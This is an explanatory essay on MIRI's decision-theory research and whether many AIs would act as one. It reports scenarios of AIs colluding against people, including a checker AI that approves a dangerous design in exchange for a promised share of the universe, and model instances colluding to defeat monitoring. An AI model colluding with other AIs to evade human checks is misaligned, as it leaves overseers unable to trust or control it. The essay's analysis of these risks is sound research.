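MIRI's researchers worked for more than a decade on predictors, copies, successors and rival programs, yet they kept assuming that one AI would end up in control. Most of their reasons for studying decision theory held even if that AI had no rival. Their work on cooperation also gave them a new argument for the assumption, since AIs that cooperate well enough may act as a single agent.

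### Why they studied decision theory

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said in 2018 that counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were confusing in ways that revealed holes in the best current understanding of good reasoning. Another defence of the work is that CDT and EDT give such strange advice in some cases that MIRI doubted whether anyone understood decision-making. On this account, the main worry was never that somebody would build CDT into an AI. An AI might learn to reason well by accident, and that would be fine if the system was safe.

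This reason needs no other agents, since Newcomb's problem can expose a flaw in CDT whether or not such a predictor exists.

A self-modifying AI also needs a design it will keep. Demski thinks this matters even if nobody plans to let the AI rewrite itself. If the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, and they have to make sure it never gets the chance. The only other agent in this problem is a successor the AI creates.

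In Dai's account, the early researchers instead thought they had to solve decision theory completely before anyone built a superhuman AI. Otherwise the AI might give in to an acausal threat, lose a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs. These dangers do require other agents, or at least an AI that believes other agents exist.

Yudkowsky gave a similar reason when he told Cohen how much an LDT agent could take from a CDT agent, so the institute's motives were mixed. But even the fear of exploitation is compatible with the singleton premise, since the exploiter could be in another galaxy.

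Dai has also called it a fluke that decision theory became central to AI safety. He had been interested in both subjects without connecting them until he saw hints from Yudkowsky, who was withholding timeless decision theory to test whether other researchers could find it. Dai says nobody at the institute came close to finding it until he posted UDT. Another researcher doubts it was a fluke and thinks similar ideas would have spread once people thought seriously about digital minds and simulations.

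### How many AIs could become one

In the 2001 plan, a singleton arises because one AI advances faster than all the others. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described a peaceful route to one. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners of a larger company have more trouble getting its managers and staff to act in their interests.

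AIs could avoid that trouble too by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design during construction, and then handing it everything they owned. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal while a trusted third party verified the changes. He noticed that this process might stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

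Dai's formula averages the AIs' prior probabilities as well as their goals. Critch later proved that AIs with different beliefs can do better by betting on those beliefs, as Alice and Bob did with the cake.

The AIs would also have to agree on the weights. One LessWrong commenter divides every conflict into bargaining over which outcome to aim for and enforcement to prevent cheating. The commenter expects AIs to manage enforcement, for instance by inspecting source code, but says that people have repeatedly failed to define a fair bargain. Another commenter proposes a way for AIs to merge without proving their honesty. They would agree on a design, build the new AI where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut themselves down.

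In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai considered what merging would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably on their savings among far more capable robots, as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs that could merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. He also thought that making an AI *corrigible*, or willing to let people shut it down or change it, might make it less competitive, because it seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that wasn't corrigible in the same way.

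*AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster by MIRI's Yudkowsky, uses the same idea against any plan that relies on a balance of power. Yudkowsky expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because joining their agreements requires reliable reasoning about a superintelligence's code, which people can't do. Two FairBots likewise cooperate only because each can prove from the other's code that the other will cooperate.

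One of his examples is about a common safety proposal, in which one AI checks another's work. In it, an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs.

1. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants.
2. The checker examines the designer's reasoning and verifies that the commitment is real.
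3. The checker approves a dangerous design, because half the universe is worth more to it than anything it could get by reporting the designer.

Yudkowsky also gives a version for readers who doubt that such commitments are possible. In this version, the designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its design, written so that the checker can see that the new superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Yudkowsky concludes that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one, even if people try to set them against each other.

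This premise differs from the one in the 2001 plan because it allows for any number of AIs, which could together still form a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Such a coalition would serve people only to the extent that some of its members cared about them. If one AI in 20 cared about people, and the combined goal gave every member equal weight, human interests would get 5 per cent of the weight.

According to Hiscott's summary (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. This claim could hold for one AI or many, but the book's main story is about a single AI, called Sable.

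Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, once asked Yudkowsky on Twitter whether several AIs might balance one another well enough to keep society stable and the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs would have a balance of power among themselves, but people would have no part in it. D'Angelo replied that one could argue something similar about lawyers. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer understand each other better than the defendant understands either of them, yet they don't usually conspire against him. However, other people would punish lawyers who did conspire, and it isn't clear who could punish a group of superintelligences.

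Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AIs can inspect each other. A company has little reason to show its AI's inner workings to a competitor's AI, and good reason to study them itself. Companies might therefore understand their own AIs better than the AIs understand each other.

Other critics point out that current AIs can't merge and may never have explicit utility functions to average. They expect AIs to get gradually better at coordinating. Defenders answer that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a joint successor, and that gradual progress could still end with many AIs acting as one. The argument is therefore more convincing about a world that already contains many superintelligences than about the period before that, when people can still watch AIs learn to coordinate and can still decide what to build next.

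### What the two-program results leave out

Some researchers treat interaction among many AIs as a subject in itself. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued for this approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually known as ARCHES. ARCHES classifies problems by whether one or several parties give the instructions, and whether one or several AI systems carry them out. Problems with several of each need their own research, because two AIs can obey their owners perfectly and still fight each other on their owners' behalf.

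*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and others, distinguishes three kinds of failure. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may conflict, and AIs may collude when people need them to compete or check each other. Yudkowsky's designer and checker are an example of collusion.

Clifton's 2020 agenda draws on research into why rational states go to war. Suppose two AIs, Row and Column, are disputing an indivisible territory worth 100 to each. Row would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so the expected value of war is 80 for Row and 0 for Column. If both trust a simulator in which Row also wins 90 per cent of the time, they can run one simulated war and give the territory to the winner. Both prefer this to fighting, because its expected value is 90 for Row and 10 for Column. But they have to agree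 on the odds, and the loser has to honour the result.

Hidden information can cause a war even when the territory is easy to divide. Suppose a strong Row would win with probability 0.9 and a weak Row with probability 0.5. Row knows which it is, but Column thinks both are equally likely. War is worth 80 to a strong Row and 40 to a weak one. Column can make one offer:

- If Column offers 81, Row accepts whether it is strong or weak, and Column keeps 19.
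- If Column offers 41, a weak Row accepts and Column keeps 59. A strong Row fights, which is worth 0 to Column. Column therefore expects 29.5.

Column does better with the lower offer, although it leads to war half the time. A strong Row can't prevent this just by saying it is strong, because a weak Row would say the same.

FairBot needs only its opponent's code, because that code contains everything that matters to the game. In a real conflict, an AI's strength would also depend on its weapons, factories and allies, and a rival couldn't learn about these by reading its code.

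Results about two players can also mislead us about a population. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asks what follows if most agents use an updateless or timeless theory, a few use CDT, and nobody knows which are which. Suppose agents are paired at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier, and let f be the fraction of agents that use an updateless or timeless theory.

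If these agents all cooperate, they average 2f. If they all defect, they get 1 each, so they cooperate when f is above one half. The CDT agents always defect and average 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f, which is one point more than the cooperators get. When f is 0.9, the cooperators average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8. If agents with higher scores become more common, the CDT agents spread until f falls to one half and the others no longer gain by cooperating. If the agents could read each other's code, the cooperators could prevent this by recognising CDT agents and defecting against them.

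People often manage such problems with institutions. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible. But laws typically don't let someone make a threat credible by asking to be locked up if he fails to carry it out. An AI that could bind itself to anything by editing its code would need some other limit on its threats. Making AIs more transparent could help or harm. A country that watches another closely may notice it building a doomsday device, but a commitment is also more useful when the other side can see it, as in the game of Chicken.

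Researchers also disagree about whether a world with one dominant AI would be safer. Clifton sees less risk of conflict in such a world but expects the full answer to be more complicated. *the polarity problem draft*, an essay about how many powerful AIs there will be, suggests that several would probably be safer for humanity. To predict the number, it compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with how long the second takes to appear. An AI that needs a month to secure its position will probably end up alone if its nearest rival is a year behind, but there will probably be several if it needs a year and the rival is a month behind.

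### Was the theory a route to safety?

Rice and Manheim collect the main criticisms of MIRI's theoretical work. These concern whether the theory would make AI safer, and none of them challenges the assumption of a single AI.

The critics and defenders often had different aims. A theory for building a safe AI has to help people understand at least one system well enough to predict how it will act, while a theory for predicting AIs in general has to do this for every system, including those trained by methods that nobody fully understands. The less ambitious aim might be enough if the first superintelligence is safe and prevents all others. In a world with many AIs from different developers, understanding one system would leave the rest unexplained.

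Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that even the less ambitious aim is achievable, because he expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further layers of theory or engineering on them. Daniel Dewey, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a precise theory might not help either, since AIXI is precisely defined but doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dai worried that the research might do harm by making AI more capable before anyone could make it safe, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

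Yudkowsky compared building AI without such a theory to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Demski wrote in 2018 that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about intelligence and agency. Developers have since built very capable systems without resolving that confusion. This supports Dewey's doubts about whether the theory would be used, but it doesn't show that developers can make such systems safe without it.

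In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai later argued that academic philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had used this line of work to show how many problems remained, instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. For example, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out logically how its choices relate to those of others. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should judge whether someone else's decision will match their own.

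### What became of the agenda

By 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on the 2004 plan as a first step. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of dangers, he says that what people value is far too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first attempt. He considered it slightly less hopeless to build a corrigible AI for the kind of limited task he had described to Cohen, but this still required one AI to get ahead of all the others, at least for a while.

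In 2024 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research, and its agent foundations team left to work independently. Yudkowsky and Soares now call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a clear and uncompromising one. A halt would need the cooperation of every government and company able to build such an AI, so MIRI's main proposal now depends on solving a multi-agent problem among people.

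Some safety researchers at AI companies still discuss decision theory. According to someone who talks with them, it comes up when they consider whether instances of a model would collude to defeat monitoring. The researchers expect that the instances probably could, but don't know how. Dai considers this interest more peripheral than the early fear that any unsolved problem in decision theory could be catastrophic.

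Demski has continued to study tiling. In late 2024 he said he knew of nobody else still working on the problem, and he was looking for funding. He wanted to extend the theory of trust beyond an AI and its successors to cover people who are unsure of their own values, and groups who disagree about values or even describe the world in different terms.

He also wanted some assurance that powerful AIs with different values would cooperate instead of fighting. Game theory provides little, because games that allow cooperation usually have many bad equilibria too. Demski hopes Payor's lemma will give AIs a more robust way to cooperate than proofs based on Löb's theorem.
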